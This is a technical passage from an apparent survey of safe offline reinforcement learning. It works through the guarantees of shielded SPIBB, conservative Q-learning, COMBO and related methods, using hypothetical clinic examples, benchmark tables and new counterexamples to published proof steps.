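Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add outside knowledge instead of a tighter bound. The user specifies which states are unsafe, which are targets, and which transitions are possible. The algorithm computes an interval for each transition probability from the data, then uses these intervals to compute each action's worst-case probability of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state. A "shield" removes actions for which this probability is too low. SPIBB then improves on a shielded behaviour policy, which spreads the probability of the removed actions evenly over the remaining ones.

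In four benchmarks with 1,000 runs each, shielding generally improved both the mean and the 1%-CVaR on small datasets. In a Pacman game with 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. Part of this gain presumably comes from the extra knowledge about unsafe states.

Shielding does not lower the number of records SPIBB needs for its guarantee, and Galesloot and colleagues again set N∧ to 7 in Wet Chicken and to 3 elsewhere. The improvement guarantee is now relative to the shielded behaviour policy, whose return can differ from that of π_β. The separate safety guarantee requires every state to have at least one action that passes the test. With seven records and a failure probability of 0.1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.46 around a single transition probability, and a wider one if it must cover all transitions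 at once. If no action passes in some state, the algorithm permits the ones that come closest there, and the safety guarantee no longer applies.

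## The conservative Q-learning guarantee, derived and worked through

The count-based methods suit problems with few states. Kumar and colleagues' conservative Q-learning (CQL) instead penalises actions that the learned policy takes more often than the behaviour policy did. This penalty works with a neural network as well as with a table. CQL's guarantee follows the three-step template from the first section. The permitted loss depends on both the number of records and the strength of the penalty, and a small example can show how they interact.

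### From the update to a chi-squared penalty

Q-learning estimates the action values Q(s, a) of the policy π under evaluation. It repeatedly moves each estimate towards a target, which is the average recorded reward for the state-action pair plus γ times the estimated value of the states that followed. If the estimate for a rare action is too high, the policy shifts towards that action and the error spreads to the targets of earlier states, and offline there is no new experience to correct it.

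CQL therefore adds a term to the usual squared error. In each round it chooses the Q that minimises

α × (mean of Q over π's actions − mean of Q over the recorded actions) + ½ × mean of (Q − target)²,

with all means taken over the states in the dataset. The conservatism constant is α, and larger values are more cautious.

If Q is a table with a separate entry for each pair, the minimum has a simple form. Let π̂_β(a|s) be the estimated behaviour policy, the fraction of recorded visits to s in which action a was taken. A small increase in Q(s, a) changes the first term at a rate of α(π(a|s) − π̂_β(a|s)) and the second at a rate of π̂_β(a|s)(Q(s, a) − target). Setting the sum to zero gives

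Q(s, a) = target − α(w − 1), where w = π(a|s)/π̂_β(a|s).

Suppose the clinic's doctors gave the new drug at 10% of visits and π gives it at 50%. The weight is 5 for the new drug and 0.56 for the standard drug. With α = 0.01, CQL lowers the new drug's estimate by 0.04 and raises the standard drug's by 0.0044. Averaged over the doctors' prescriptions, the two changes cancel. Averaged over π's prescriptions, they lower the estimate by 0.0178, which is α times the chi-squared divergence of 1.78. This holds in general, because

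mean of (w − 1) over π's actions = Σₐ π(a|s)²/π̂_β(a|s) − 1 = χ²(s),

where χ²(s) is the divergence between π and π̂_β in state s.

An earlier version of the update in the same paper only lowers estimates, by αw, which would penalise even the behaviour policy by α at every step. Raising the estimates of recorded actions removes this penalty. Kumar and colleagues also prove that the behaviour policy is the only distribution under which the update can safely raise estimates, because any other choice would give some policy a bonus instead of a penalty.

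Subtracting α(w − 1) from every target has the same effect as subtracting it from every reward in the empirical model. CQL's estimate of π's return is therefore

Ĵ(π) − (α/(1 − γ)) × mean of χ²(s),

where the mean is over the states that π visits in the empirical model, with discounting. Theorem 3.5 in the paper states that choosing the policy with the highest estimate amounts to maximising this expression. CQL thus maximises the return in the empirical model minus a charge for distance from the behaviour policy, although its update never mentions a distance.

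Other methods use similar penalties. *Conservative State Value Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* follows the same two-theorem template but puts the penalty on states instead of actions. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) uses the chi-squared divergence to make language-model training from preference data more cautious.

### A lower bound on estimated values

Theorem 3.2 concerns CQL's estimates. For a given policy π, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated value of every recorded state is at most

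true value − α × (discounted sum of χ² from that state onwards) + (discounted sum of sampling errors).

If α is large enough for the penalty to outweigh the sampling errors, the estimate is a lower bound on the true value.

In the single-visit clinic, the policy that always prescribes the new drug has a chi-squared divergence of 9. With 100 records of the new drug, the sampling error can be as large as 0.148, so α must be at least 0.148/9 ≈ 0.016. The condition in the paper's main text would give only 0.005, because it uses the number of records for the state (1,000) instead of the action (100). The assumed error bounds support the condition in the appendix, which uses the action's count.

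Such a lower bound does not show that the policy is better than the behaviour policy, because the behaviour policy's return does not appear in the theorem. With α = 1, for example, the estimate for the new-drug policy is 0.7 − 9 = −8.3, which is a valid lower bound on its success rate but does not help the clinic decide whether to change its current practice.

Kumar and colleagues checked the estimates on three datasets from a simulated hopping robot, using neural networks. CQL's estimates were below the actual returns by 43, 11 and 7. The version that only lowers estimates underestimated them by 151, 23 and 157. A common alternative trains several networks and uses the lowest estimate, but even with 20 networks it overestimated the returns by about 2,500 to 885,000. These results support the lower bound, but they don't test the guarantee relative to the behaviour policy.

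### The bound on the true return

That guarantee is Theorem 3.6. Let π̂ be the policy that maximises the penalised return. With probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π̂) ≥ J(π̂_β) − ζ,

where

ζ = 2K × mean of √( |A|(1 + χ²(s)) / n(s) ) − ( Ĵ(π̂) − Ĵ(π̂_β) )

and

K = C_r/(1 − γ) + γR_max C_T/(1 − γ)².

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π̂_β | Estimated behaviour policy, from the action frequencies in the data |
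| J, Ĵ | Return in the real environment and in the empirical model |
| n(s) | Number of records of state s |
| \|A\| | Number of actions |
| χ²(s) | Chi-squared divergence between π̂ and π̂_β in state s |
| Mean | Average over the states that π̂ visits in the empirical model, with discounting |
| R_max | Largest absolute value of a reward |
| C_r | Constant such that the average reward recorded for a pair with n(s, a) records is off by at most C_r/√n(s, a) |
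| C_T | The same for the next-state probabilities, measured by L1 distance |

The conservatism constant α affects this formula only by determining π̂, which in turn determines the divergence and the gain.

Kumar and colleagues note that their bound depends on the horizon and the counts in a similar way to the bound in the SPIBB theorem. Their bound averages over the states that the learned policy visits, whereas the bound of Petrik and colleagues for the unconstrained method depends on the worst-sampled pair anywhere. A poorly sampled state therefore loosens the bound only slightly if π̂ rarely visits it.

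### The proof

The first step bounds the gain. The estimated behaviour policy was one of the candidates, and its penalty is zero. Because π̂ has the highest penalised return,

Ĵ(π̂) − (α/(1 − γ)) × mean of χ²(s) ≥ Ĵ(π̂_β).

The gain is therefore at least α/(1 − γ) times the mean divergence, and it is never negative.

The second step bounds the error in the rewards for an arbitrary policy π. In state s, the error in π's average reward is at most the sum over actions of π(a|s)C_r/√n(s, a). By the definition of the estimated behaviour policy, n(s, a) = n(s)π̂_β(a|s), so the error is at most

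(C_r/√n(s)) × Σₐ π(a|s)/√π̂_β(a|s).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of |A| non-negative numbers is at most √|A| times the square root of the sum of their squares. The squares here are π(a|s)²/π̂_β(a|s), which add up to 1 + χ²(s). The error in state s is therefore at most C_r√(|A|(1 + χ²(s))/n(s)), and the discounted sum over all future steps contributes the factor 1/(1 − γ).

This step can loosen the bound unnecessarily. If π always takes the same action in a state, the sum has only one non-zero term, which is exactly √(1 + χ²(s)), so the factor √|A| isn't needed. That factor increases the error term by 41% with two actions and multiplies it by ten with 100 actions.

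The third step deals with transitions. Even if all rewards are exact, π may visit states in different proportions in the empirical model and in the real environment. An error in one transition can affect the rest of the trajectory, so the L1 distance between the two sets of visit shares is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the average error in the next-state probabilities. Multiplying by R_max/(1 − γ) converts this distance into a difference in return. The errors in the next-state probabilities involve the same sum over actions as before, so the Cauchy–Schwarz bound applies again. Adding the two parts gives

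|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ e(π) = K × mean of √( |A|(1 + χ²(s)) / n(s) ),

where the mean and the divergence now refer to π.

Finally, applying this bound to both policies and using the identity from the first section gives

ζ = e(π̂) + e(π̂_β) − ( Ĵ(π̂) − Ĵ(π̂_β) ).

To reach the published formula, Kumar and colleagues replace e(π̂_β) with e(π̂), which gives the factor of 2.

### What the theorem assumes

The proof relies on six assumptions:

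- All rewards lie between −R_max and R_max.
- The error bounds with C_r and C_T hold for all pairs at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. Kumar and colleagues assume this. For independent records, Hoeffding's and Weissman's inequalities supply the constants, but C_T then grows roughly with the square root of the number of states.
- Every action occurs at least once in every recorded state. An action with no records would have an infinite weight, so for any α > 0 the exact method would never choose it.
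- Q is a table. Kumar and colleagues extend the lower bound on estimated values to linear functions and, under idealised training, to neural networks. They give no such extension of Theorem 3.6.
- π̂ is the exact maximiser of the penalised return. The version they tested instead lowers a smoothed maximum of Q over the actions, and it improves the policy in small steps.
- The comparator is the estimated behaviour policy. A guarantee relative to the true one needs the extra term that Simão and colleagues derived.

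The constants can be large. In the monthly clinic, with two states, two drugs, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's and Weissman's inequalities give C_r ≈ 1.7 and C_T ≈ 3.6, so K is about 340. Nearly all of K comes from the transition term. Even if the learned policy is identical to the estimated behaviour policy, each state needs about 930,000 records before ζ falls to 1, when the maximum return is 10.

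### A gap in the last step

Kumar and colleagues justify replacing e(π̂_β) with e(π̂) by comparing the two errors state by state. The divergence of π̂_β from itself is zero, so its error in any state, √(|A|/n(s)), is no larger than π̂'s, √(|A|(1 + χ²(s))/n(s)). But e(π̂_β) averages over the states the behaviour policy visits, while e(π̂) averages over the states the learned policy visits. If the learned policy avoids poorly sampled states, e(π̂) can be smaller than e(π̂_β).

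The following counterexample is a new check and does not come from the literature. At the first visit, a doctor refers each patient either to a central hospital or to one of 100 local clinics chosen at random, and the patient stays there for all later visits. The doctors send half of the patients to the hospital. In the data the hospital looks slightly better, and α is small enough that the learned policy sends everyone there. At later visits the available treatments look equally good, so both policies choose them in the same proportions. With γ = 0.9 and 10,000 records that match the behaviour policy's visits, the numbers are:

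| State | Records | Share of visits, behaviour policy | Share of visits, learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First visit | 1,000 | 10% | 10% |
| Central hospital | 4,500 | 45% | 90% |
| Each local clinic | 45 | 0.45% | 0% |

The mean of √((1 + χ²(s))/n(s)) is 0.077 for the behaviour policy and 0.018 for the learned policy. The proof requires the behaviour policy's mean to be no larger than the learned policy's, but it is more than four times as large. The correct sum is 0.077 + 0.018 = 0.095, while the published formula uses 2 × 0.018 = 0.036. The step can also fail with a single local clinic, for example when the doctors send 90% of patients to the hospital and the two means are 0.0152 and 0.0133.

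The gap affects the theorem's conclusion as well as its proof. Suppose there are two treatments, used equally often, and the transition probabilities are known, so C_T = 0. If every local clinic is better than its records suggest by as much as the error bounds allow, sending everyone to the hospital loses about 0.95C_r. Under the published ζ, the loss should be at most about 0.51C_r. In practice the errors at 100 clinics would mostly cancel, so a failure this large would be very unlikely. But the proof does not use this cancellation, and the stated assumptions do not imply it.

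The fix is to keep the two errors separate, as in the formula just before the last step. If the records match the behaviour policy's visits, the additional error e(π̂_β) is at most K√(|S||A|/N), where |S| is the number of states and N is the total number of records. This bound does not depend on α or on the learned policy, and it shrinks as the dataset grows.

*COMBO* (2021), a follow-up to CQL, adds simulated experience from a learned model to the training data. Its proof keeps the behaviour policy's error as a separate term, but its main result leaves the term out. *Conservative Data Sharing for Multi-Task Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) drops the corresponding terms on the grounds that the learned policy's error dominates them.

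### A worked example in α and n

With only one state, both policies visit the same state, so the last step is valid. Suppose that in the single-visit clinic, the standard drug's success rate in the data is 50% instead of 60%. The new drug's rate is still 70%, and the doctors still prescribe it to 10% of patients. There are no later visits, so γ = 0 and K = C_r. Hoeffding's inequality for two actions at δ = 0.05 gives C_r = √(ln(80)/2) ≈ 1.48.

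Let p be the new drug's share under the learned policy. The chi-squared divergence is (p − 0.1)²/0.1 + (p − 0.1)²/0.9 = (p − 0.1)²/0.09, so CQL maximises

0.5(1 − p) + 0.7p − α(p − 0.1)²/0.09.

Setting the derivative to zero gives p = 0.1 + 0.009/α, which reaches 1 at α = 0.01. For any smaller α, everyone receives the new drug. The theorem's permitted loss is

ζ = 2 × 1.48 × √( 2(1 + χ²)/n ) − 0.2(p − 0.1).

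The last column of the table keeps the two sampling errors separate.

| Patients | α | New drug's share | χ² | Error term | Gain | ζ, as published | ζ, separate errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 100% | 9 | 0.419 | 0.180 | 0.239 | 0.096 |
| 1,000 | 0.059 | 25.3% | 0.259 | 0.149 | 0.031 | 0.118 | 0.110 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10.9% | 0.0009 | 0.132 | 0.002 | 0.131 | 0.131 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 100% | 9 | 0.132 | 0.180 | −0.048 | −0.093 |
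| 10,000 | 0.059 | 25.3% | 0.259 | 0.047 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10.9% | 0.0009 | 0.042 | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.040 |

With 1,000 patients, the permitted loss in the published formula is smallest at α = 0.059, where CQL raises the new drug's share to about a quarter. Switching everyone would double that loss, because the error term grows faster than the gain. With 10,000 patients, switching everyone has a certified gain of 0.048.

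The α that gives the smallest ζ falls as the data grow. It is 0.21 with 100 patients, 0.059 with 1,000 and 0.014 with 4,000. From about 4,400 patients, any α up to 0.01 gives the smallest ζ, because all of these values switch everyone to the new drug. The first certified improvement comes at about 5,400 patients. A user can compute ζ for many values of α and keep the best one without weakening the guarantee, because the error bounds for the two drugs cover every policy at once.

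The best α also depends on how the proof handles the errors. If the proof keeps them separate, the best value with 1,000 patients is 0.014 instead of 0.059, and the learned policy gives the new drug to about three quarters of patients. The data and the algorithm are the same in both cases, but a looser bound overstates the benefit of caution.

These figures are all relative to the estimated behaviour policy. With δ′ = 0.01, the general term of Simão and colleagues adds 0.07 for 10,000 patients and raises the failure probability to 7%. The certified gain of 0.048 over the estimated policy then disappears, and the guarantee allows a loss of up to 0.022 relative to the doctors' true policy.

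### Why a large α does not make ζ small

As α grows, the learned policy approaches the estimated behaviour policy and its true loss approaches zero. But ζ approaches 0.132 with 1,000 patients and 0.042 with 10,000, because the three-step template counts the same sampling error twice.

Comparing the two drugs directly avoids this problem. With 1,000 patients, the same error bounds put the new drug's true success rate at 0.552 or more and the standard drug's at 0.549 or less. If the bounds hold, switching everyone to the new drug therefore cannot reduce the success rate. Theorem 3.6 allows a loss of up to 0.239 for the same switch, mostly because of the way its proof adds up the errors.

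Raising α can lower the guaranteed gain. The lower bound on the gain is α/(1 − γ) times the mean divergence, and the divergence shrinks as the policy responds to a larger α. In the clinic, for α of 0.01 or more, χ² = 0.0009/α², so the total penalty is 0.0009/α, which halves when α doubles.

The analysis in *COMBO* has this problem. Its ζ contains a term of the form −αC/(1 − γ), where C is a positive lower bound on how much the learned policy's average penalty exceeds the behaviour policy's, before multiplying by α. The paper argues that a large enough α makes ζ negative, which would follow if C stayed fixed as α grew. In the one-state clinic without simulated data, however, C is at most 0.0009/α², so the term goes to zero as α increases.

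The condition in Theorem 3.2 has a similar limit when applied to the policy CQL learns. The total penalty must exceed the policy's possible sampling error. With 1,000 patients, no α satisfies this. The penalty peaks at 0.09, when α = 0.01, but the learned policy's sampling error could then be 0.148. With 10,000 patients, the condition holds only for α between about 0.005 and 0.033. Increasing α makes the estimates for a fixed policy more pessimistic, but it also changes which policy CQL learns.

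In a problem with many states, the number of records usually varies from state to state, and by the same reasoning the best α would vary too. CQL uses a single α everywhere. *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) identifies this as a weakness when the behaviour policy is consistent in some states and erratic in others.

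## Choosing α in practice: benchmarks and uneven data

In the single-visit clinic, the number of records determined the best α. Kumar and colleagues don't report calculating α this way for their own experiments. They set it by trial, using the theory at most to decide whether to raise or lower it.

### The values used in the experiments

The CQL paper's Atari experiments train on play recorded from an online learning agent. For each dataset size, all five games used the same α. Theorem 3.2 gives a condition on α that makes CQL's estimate a lower bound. If all state-action counts grow in proportion to the dataset size n, the α it requires is proportional to 1/√n. The last column applies this scaling, starting from the α used for the smallest dataset.

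| Dataset | α used | α if proportional to 1/√n |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the agent's records | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 10% of the agent's records | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| First 20% of the agent's records | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The α values fall with more data, as the theory suggests, and slightly faster than the rule predicts. However, the 20% dataset contains only the agent's early play, so it differs in quality as well as size. The scores also don't show how much worse CQL would have done with a different α. In the game Asterix, CQL scored 592 with 1% of the data and 156 with 10%, but both α and the dataset had changed.

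On simulated robot tasks from D4RL, a public collection of offline datasets, Kumar and colleagues tried a fixed α of 5.0 and a version that adjusts α during training. The adjustable version compares a smoothed maximum of Q over all actions with the average Q of the recorded actions. α rises when the gap exceeds a budget τ and falls towards zero when the gap is smaller. The user therefore chooses τ instead of α, and a smaller τ is more cautious.

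Automatic adjustment mattered most in AntMaze, where a four-legged robot navigates a maze. Success rates were 53% with it and 21% without it in one medium maze, 15% and 2% in one large maze, and 14% and 5% in another. Differences on the walking tasks were mostly small.

Kumar and colleagues tried budgets τ of 2, 5 and 10. With τ = 2, α sometimes rose into the millions and the value estimates fell to around minus one million. With τ = 10, some estimates on human demonstrations rose above one million. They chose 10 for the walking robots and 5 for a robotic hand and a kitchen robot by looking only at the predicted values, so they needed no trials in the environment. This check can detect runaway estimates, but it can't show which of two stable settings gives the better policy.

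One possible reason a small budget fails is that the smoothed maximum, ln Σₐ exp Q(s, a), exceeds the average Q of the recorded actions by at least the entropy of the behaviour policy. If the budget τ is below the average entropy, no Q can meet it, and α keeps rising throughout training. For doctors who prescribe two drugs in proportions of 90% and 10%, the entropy is 0.33. For a robot with six motors, each set at random between −1 and 1, it is 6 ln 2 ≈ 4.2, so no Q can meet a budget of 2 on such data.

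### Scores against behavioural cloning

D4RL scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. Kumar and colleagues compare CQL with behavioural cloning on 35 D4RL tasks. Behavioural cloning trains a network to imitate the recorded actions, so it serves as a stand-in for the behaviour policy. The main version of CQL scored higher than cloning on 31 tasks, the same on one and lower on three.

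| Task | Behavioural cloning | CQL |
|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, medium-expert data | 11.3 | 98.7 |
| Hopper, random-expert data | 10.1 | 110.5 |
| AntMaze, medium maze, "play" data | 0.0 | 61.2 |
| Kitchen, complete demonstrations | 33.8 | 43.8 |
| Hopper, medium-expert data | 111.9 | 111.0 |
| Halfcheetah, expert data | 107.0 | 104.8 |
| Robotic hand with a pen, cloned data | 56.9 | 39.2 |

The cloning score behind the seemingly enormous gain on walker2d is doubtful. All five comparison scores in that row are identical to those for a different walker2d dataset, so they are probably a copying error. *COMBO* reports 6.4 for cloning on the same task, while Singh and colleagues report 107.5 for cloning and 108.8 for CQL. The benchmark's datasets have also changed over time, and *Conservative State Value Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* notes that CQL's original scores came from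 the first version.

Even a correct cloning score can understate the behaviour policy's performance. "Medium-expert" data combine trajectories from an expert and a partly trained policy, and a network that blends the two can perform much worse than the average recorded trajectory. Comparing against the average return in the data is more direct. *COMBO* reports this average for three tasks with altered rewards, and CQL beat that average on all three. In one task, a robot arm had to close a door after learning mostly from attempts to open it. The success rate in the data was 5%, and CQL reached 37%.

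CQL can perform much worse than the behaviour policy when that policy is already good. On expert data for a robotic hand using a hammer, *Conservative State Value Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports scores of 86.7 for CQL and 125.6 for behaviour cloning. No theorem rules out such a shortfall, since nobody computed ζ for these tasks.

The benchmark also can't test the failure probability δ. D4RL provides only one dataset per task, and Kumar and colleagues averaged over four training runs on each dataset. Estimating a failure rate requires many datasets from the same behaviour policy, as in the count-based experiments.

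The check of predicted values on three hopper datasets, described in the previous section, comes closer to testing a theorem. BEAR, which restricts the policy without lowering its value estimates, overestimated the returns by 66, 1,399 and 4. Removing the term that raises the values of recorded actions made CQL too cautious, and its return on the medium hopper dataset fell from 1,866 to 1,028.

### Why the theorem does not cover neural networks

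Theorem 3.6, CQL's guarantee relative to the estimated behaviour policy, treats Q as a table. Exact states rarely repeat in Atari images or robot sensor readings. In a state that appears only once, the estimated behaviour policy takes the recorded action with probability 1, so tabular CQL would copy that action however small α was. A neural network can do better because data from similar states influence each other's estimates, but the theorem does not account for similarity between states.

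The formula also gives no useful number in this case. Suppose γ = 0.99, rewards are at most 1, each state has one record, and the constants C_r and C_T are both only 1. The factor K is then 100 + 9,900 = 10,000, so the error term is at least 20,000√|A|, while no return can exceed 100. With continuous actions, the bound is infinite because |A| is infinite.

In Kumar and colleagues' extension of the lower bound on estimated values, the linear version represents Q as a weighted sum of features. Such a sum may not fit the true values and can overestimate them. The average estimate over the dataset's states is still a lower bound if

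α ≥ (average overestimate caused by the poor fit) / (average penalty for each unit of α).

The numerator compares the fitted values with exact ones, which the user does not have. The neural-network version applies the same argument to the network's gradients. It assumes that each round takes one gradient step, small enough that the network is almost linear over it. Both results leave out sampling error for simplicity.

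A related theorem requires the policy to change slowly while CQL updates its values. Kumar and colleagues therefore used a lower learning rate for the policy than for Q. They again chose the exact value by trial, testing three rates and keeping the lowest, 0.00003.

### One α for states that differ

Singh and colleagues illustrate the weakness of a single α with a maze of narrow corridors and wide rooms. In the corridors, the recorded actions always lead towards the goal. In the rooms, the behaviour policy chooses the direction away from the exit 80% of the time. CQL failed to reach the goal at every α they tried. Large values kept it too close to the behaviour policy in the rooms, while small values let it hit the walls in the corridors.

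The single-visit clinic can show the same conflict in numbers. Suppose there are two types of patient:

- Type A has 10,000 patients, of whom 10% received the new drug. It did 10 percentage points better than the standard drug, and 1,000 records support that estimate.
- Type B has 1,000 patients, of whom 1% received the new drug. It did 30 points better, but with only ten records the difference could easily be luck.

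If the doctors give the new drug to a share b of patients and its apparent advantage is g, CQL raises that share to b + g·b(1 − b)/(2α), up to a maximum of 1.

| α | New drug's share, type A | Gain in type A's success rate | New drug's share, type B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 100% | 0.090 | 31% |
| 0.03 | 25% | 0.015 | 6% |
| 0.15 | 13% | 0.003 | 2% |

Limiting type B to 2% on such weak evidence requires α = 0.15, which removes almost all of type A's gain. Using a separate α for each type would avoid this conflict. CQL penalizes rare actions more heavily, but its penalty depends only on the proportions of actions in a state, not on the number of records.

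Singh and colleagues measure this unevenness with a quantity they call differential concentrability:

C_diff(π) = mean of ( √(χ²(s₁)/μ(s₁)) − √(χ²(s₂)/μ(s₂)) )².

Here s₁ and s₂ are drawn independently from the states π visits, χ²(s) is the divergence between π and π_β in state s, and μ(s) is that state's share of the records. C_diff is zero if the ratio χ²/μ is the same in every state, even if π is far from π_β.

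Their theorem asks how much improvement is possible if the user will tolerate a loss of at most ζ. Let π_α be the policy learned with a given α, N the number of records, and c a factor that grows with √ln(|S||A|/δ). A value of α is acceptable if

(c/(1 − γ)²) √( C_diff(π_α)/N ) − (α/(1 − γ)) × mean of χ²(s) ≤ ζ.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the improvement over π_β is then at most the largest value of h(α)/(1 − γ)² among the acceptable α, where h is a decreasing function. Uneven data raise the first term, which requires a larger α and so lowers the cap on improvement. This holds even if the user knows the best α.

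The cap falls because a higher α keeps the policy closer to π_β. Take α < α′, and let D and D′ be the total discounted divergences of the two learned policies, π and π′. Each policy is the best for its own α, so

Ĵ(π) − αD ≥ Ĵ(π′) − αD′ and Ĵ(π′) − α′D′ ≥ Ĵ(π) − α′D.

Adding the inequalities gives (α′ − α)(D − D′) ≥ 0, so D′ cannot exceed D. Singh and colleagues also show that the improvement is at most a constant times the mean divergence.

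Two steps in the theorem's argument do not hold in general; both checks here are new. The explanation assumes that the total penalty, α times the mean divergence, grows with α. But in the previous section's clinic example, that penalty halves whenever α doubles beyond 0.01. A sufficiently large α still meets the condition because C_diff shrinks as the policy approaches π_β.

The proof also uses C_diff as a lower bound on the square of the mean of √(χ²/μ). Suppose a policy visits ten states equally often and departs from π_β in only one of them, where χ²/μ = 1. The squared mean is 0.01, but C_diff is 0.18, so the bound fails. With m equally visited states, the correct lower bound is C_diff/(2(m − 1)), so the theorem can greatly exaggerate the effect of unevenness when there are many states. The maze and clinic examples still show a conflict over α, but the theorem is not a reliable measure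 of its size.

### Reweighting the penalty

CQL raises the values of all recorded actions, including bad ones that the behaviour policy took often. CQL (ReDS), proposed by Singh and colleagues, cancels much of this increase for the bad actions. It trains an additional policy, ρ, to imitate the recorded actions, giving more weight to those whose estimated value is below the state's average. It then lowers Q under an equal mixture of the learned policy and ρ, whereas CQL uses the learned policy alone.

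In the maze's rooms, ρ learns the common but useless moves, so their values no longer rise and the learned policy can stop using them. In the corridors, the data contain few alternative actions, and the penalty still discourages unrecorded moves. A single α can therefore allow large changes in the rooms and small changes in the corridors. Singh and colleagues derive the method's penalised objective, but their analysis of the method gives no permitted loss ζ.

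The method reached the goal in 80% of attempts in the maze. The table shows success rates on harder tasks. Its second column gives the standard deviation of the divergence across states, which Singh and colleagues use as a practical measure of unevenness. They measured it once for each kind of AntMaze dataset.

| Task | Unevenness | CQL | CQL (ReDS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze, medium, noisy data | 18 | 55 | 73 |
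| AntMaze, medium, biased data | 9 | 73 | 74 |
| AntMaze, large, noisy data | 18 | 42 | 53 |
| AntMaze, large, biased data | 9 | 50 | 45 |
| Robot arm, pick and place | 48.7 | 6.5 | 15.1 |
| Robot arm, easy sorting | 7.9 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| Robot arm, hard sorting | 59.6 | 6.1 | 23.1 |

The gains are largest on the more uneven datasets within each group, which supports the explanation. On D4RL's own AntMaze datasets the measure is only 2, so the standard benchmark hardly tests this problem. For pick and place, the behaviour policy succeeded 4% of the time, so both methods improved on it.

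For the AntMaze and robot-arm results, Singh and colleagues chose the best saved version of each policy by its true performance, citing the lack of an effective offline alternative. The comparison between methods is fair, but a user with only the dataset could not choose policies this way and might get lower scores.

### Guarantees for simulated data and unfamiliar states

The method in *COMBO* lowers values on simulated state-action pairs and raises them on recorded ones. If f is the share of real records in the training data, the permitted loss has the form

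ζ = k₁f × mean of √(|A|/n(s)) χ²(s) + k₂(1 − f) × (model error) − αC/(1 − γ),

where k₁ and k₂ are of order γ/(1 − γ)². Relying more on the model reduces the count term but increases the model-error term. The last term can shrink as α grows, as the previous section showed.

The main statement defines model error as the distance between the learned model and the empirical model. For the argument to hold, it must be the distance between the learned model and the real environment, which cannot be computed from the dataset. Otherwise, a user could remove both error terms without collecting more data, by using the empirical model as the learned model and setting f = 0.

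*Conservative State Value Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* instead lowers the estimated values V(s) of unfamiliar states. Let d(s) be how often a chosen sampling method produces state s, and μ(s) the state's share of the data. With a table, each update gives

V(s) = target − α( d(s)/μ(s) − 1 ).

If a state makes up 1% of the data and 5% of the samples, its value falls by 4α. A state that never appears among the samples gains α. The permitted loss closely follows CQL's:

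ζ = 2K × mean of c√(1 + χ²(s)) − ( Ĵ(π̂) − Ĵ(π̂_β) ).

The formula has a constant c in place of CQL's √(|A|/n(s)). The main text does not define c, so the formula can't be used to calculate how ζ changes with more data.

The lower bound on the gain is also weaker than in CQL. It is α/(1 − γ) times the mean of d/μ − 1 over the states that π̂ visits. This mean is non-negative if d matches those visits but can be negative for other choices of d. A policy that stays in states the sampler misses would receive a bonus and could have a lower return in the empirical model than the behaviour policy.

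| Guarantee | What the method penalises | Count term | Main obstacle to computing ζ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | Actions taken more often than in the data | √(\|A\|/n(s)) | Needs repeated records of each state |
| COMBO | Simulated state-action pairs | Same term weighted by f, plus model error | Distance between the learned model and reality |
| Conservative state value estimation | Unfamiliar states | Constant c | c is undefined in the main text |

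The practical algorithm for state values also keeps the policy close to the recorded actions, because a penalty on states does not stop the policy from choosing a rare action in a familiar state. A second constant controls how strongly estimated values can override imitation. It was 3.0 for some types of dataset and 0.1 for others, while a budget τ adjusted α as in CQL. On 12 robotic-hand tasks, the method averaged 53.8, compared with 40.3 for CQL and 36.7 for cloning. The method's guarantee does not cover the second constant or the neural networks.

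### Tuning without trials in the environment

Testing several values of α in the real environment defeats the purpose of offline learning. The authors of *COMBO* therefore chose α and f from the data alone. They trained with a small set of candidate settings and kept the one with the lowest value of

(average Q on simulated pairs) − (average Q on recorded pairs).

A low value suggests that the method is not overestimating unfamiliar actions. But α multiplies this same quantity in the training objective. For fixed training targets, the same two-inequality argument as above shows that a larger α can never increase it. The rule therefore tends to favour the most cautious candidate, and it does not measure how much that caution reduces improvement.

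The rule nevertheless worked well on the three tasks with altered rewards.

| Task | Average in the data | CQL | COMBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah, jumping | −1,023 | 741 | 5,309 |
| Ant, running at an angle | 867 | 2,473 | 2,777 |
| Robot arm, closing a door | 5% | 36.7% | 98.3% |

These scores show that offline tuning can find settings that far outperform the behaviour policy. They do not isolate the rule's contribution, because COMBO also differs from CQL in using simulated data.

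## Penalties that shrink with the data: pessimistic value iteration

CQL applies the same α in a state with ten records as in a state with ten thousand. Pessimistic value iteration instead lowers each estimate by a bound on its error, and this penalty shrinks as records accumulate. The conservatism constant then comes from a theorem, and the guarantee holds relative to any policy that the data cover.

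### Choosing between three drugs

Suppose that 1,000 patients each made one visit and the doctors chose among three drugs. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, analyse a rule that subtracts a penalty from each observed success rate:

b(a) = √( ln(2|A|/δ) / (2n(a)) ),

where n(a) is the number of patients who received drug a and |A| is the number of drugs. This is Hoeffding's error bound with a union bound over the drugs, so subtracting it leaves a lower confidence bound (LCB) on the true success rate. The learner picks the drug with the highest lower bound. At δ = 0.05 the numbers are:

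| Drug | Patients | Observed success rate | Penalty | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 800 | 60% | 0.055 | 0.545 |
| New | 190 | 70% | 0.112 | 0.588 |
| Experimental | 10 | 90% | 0.489 | 0.411 |

The experimental drug has the best record, but only ten patients took it, so the LCB rule picks the new drug.

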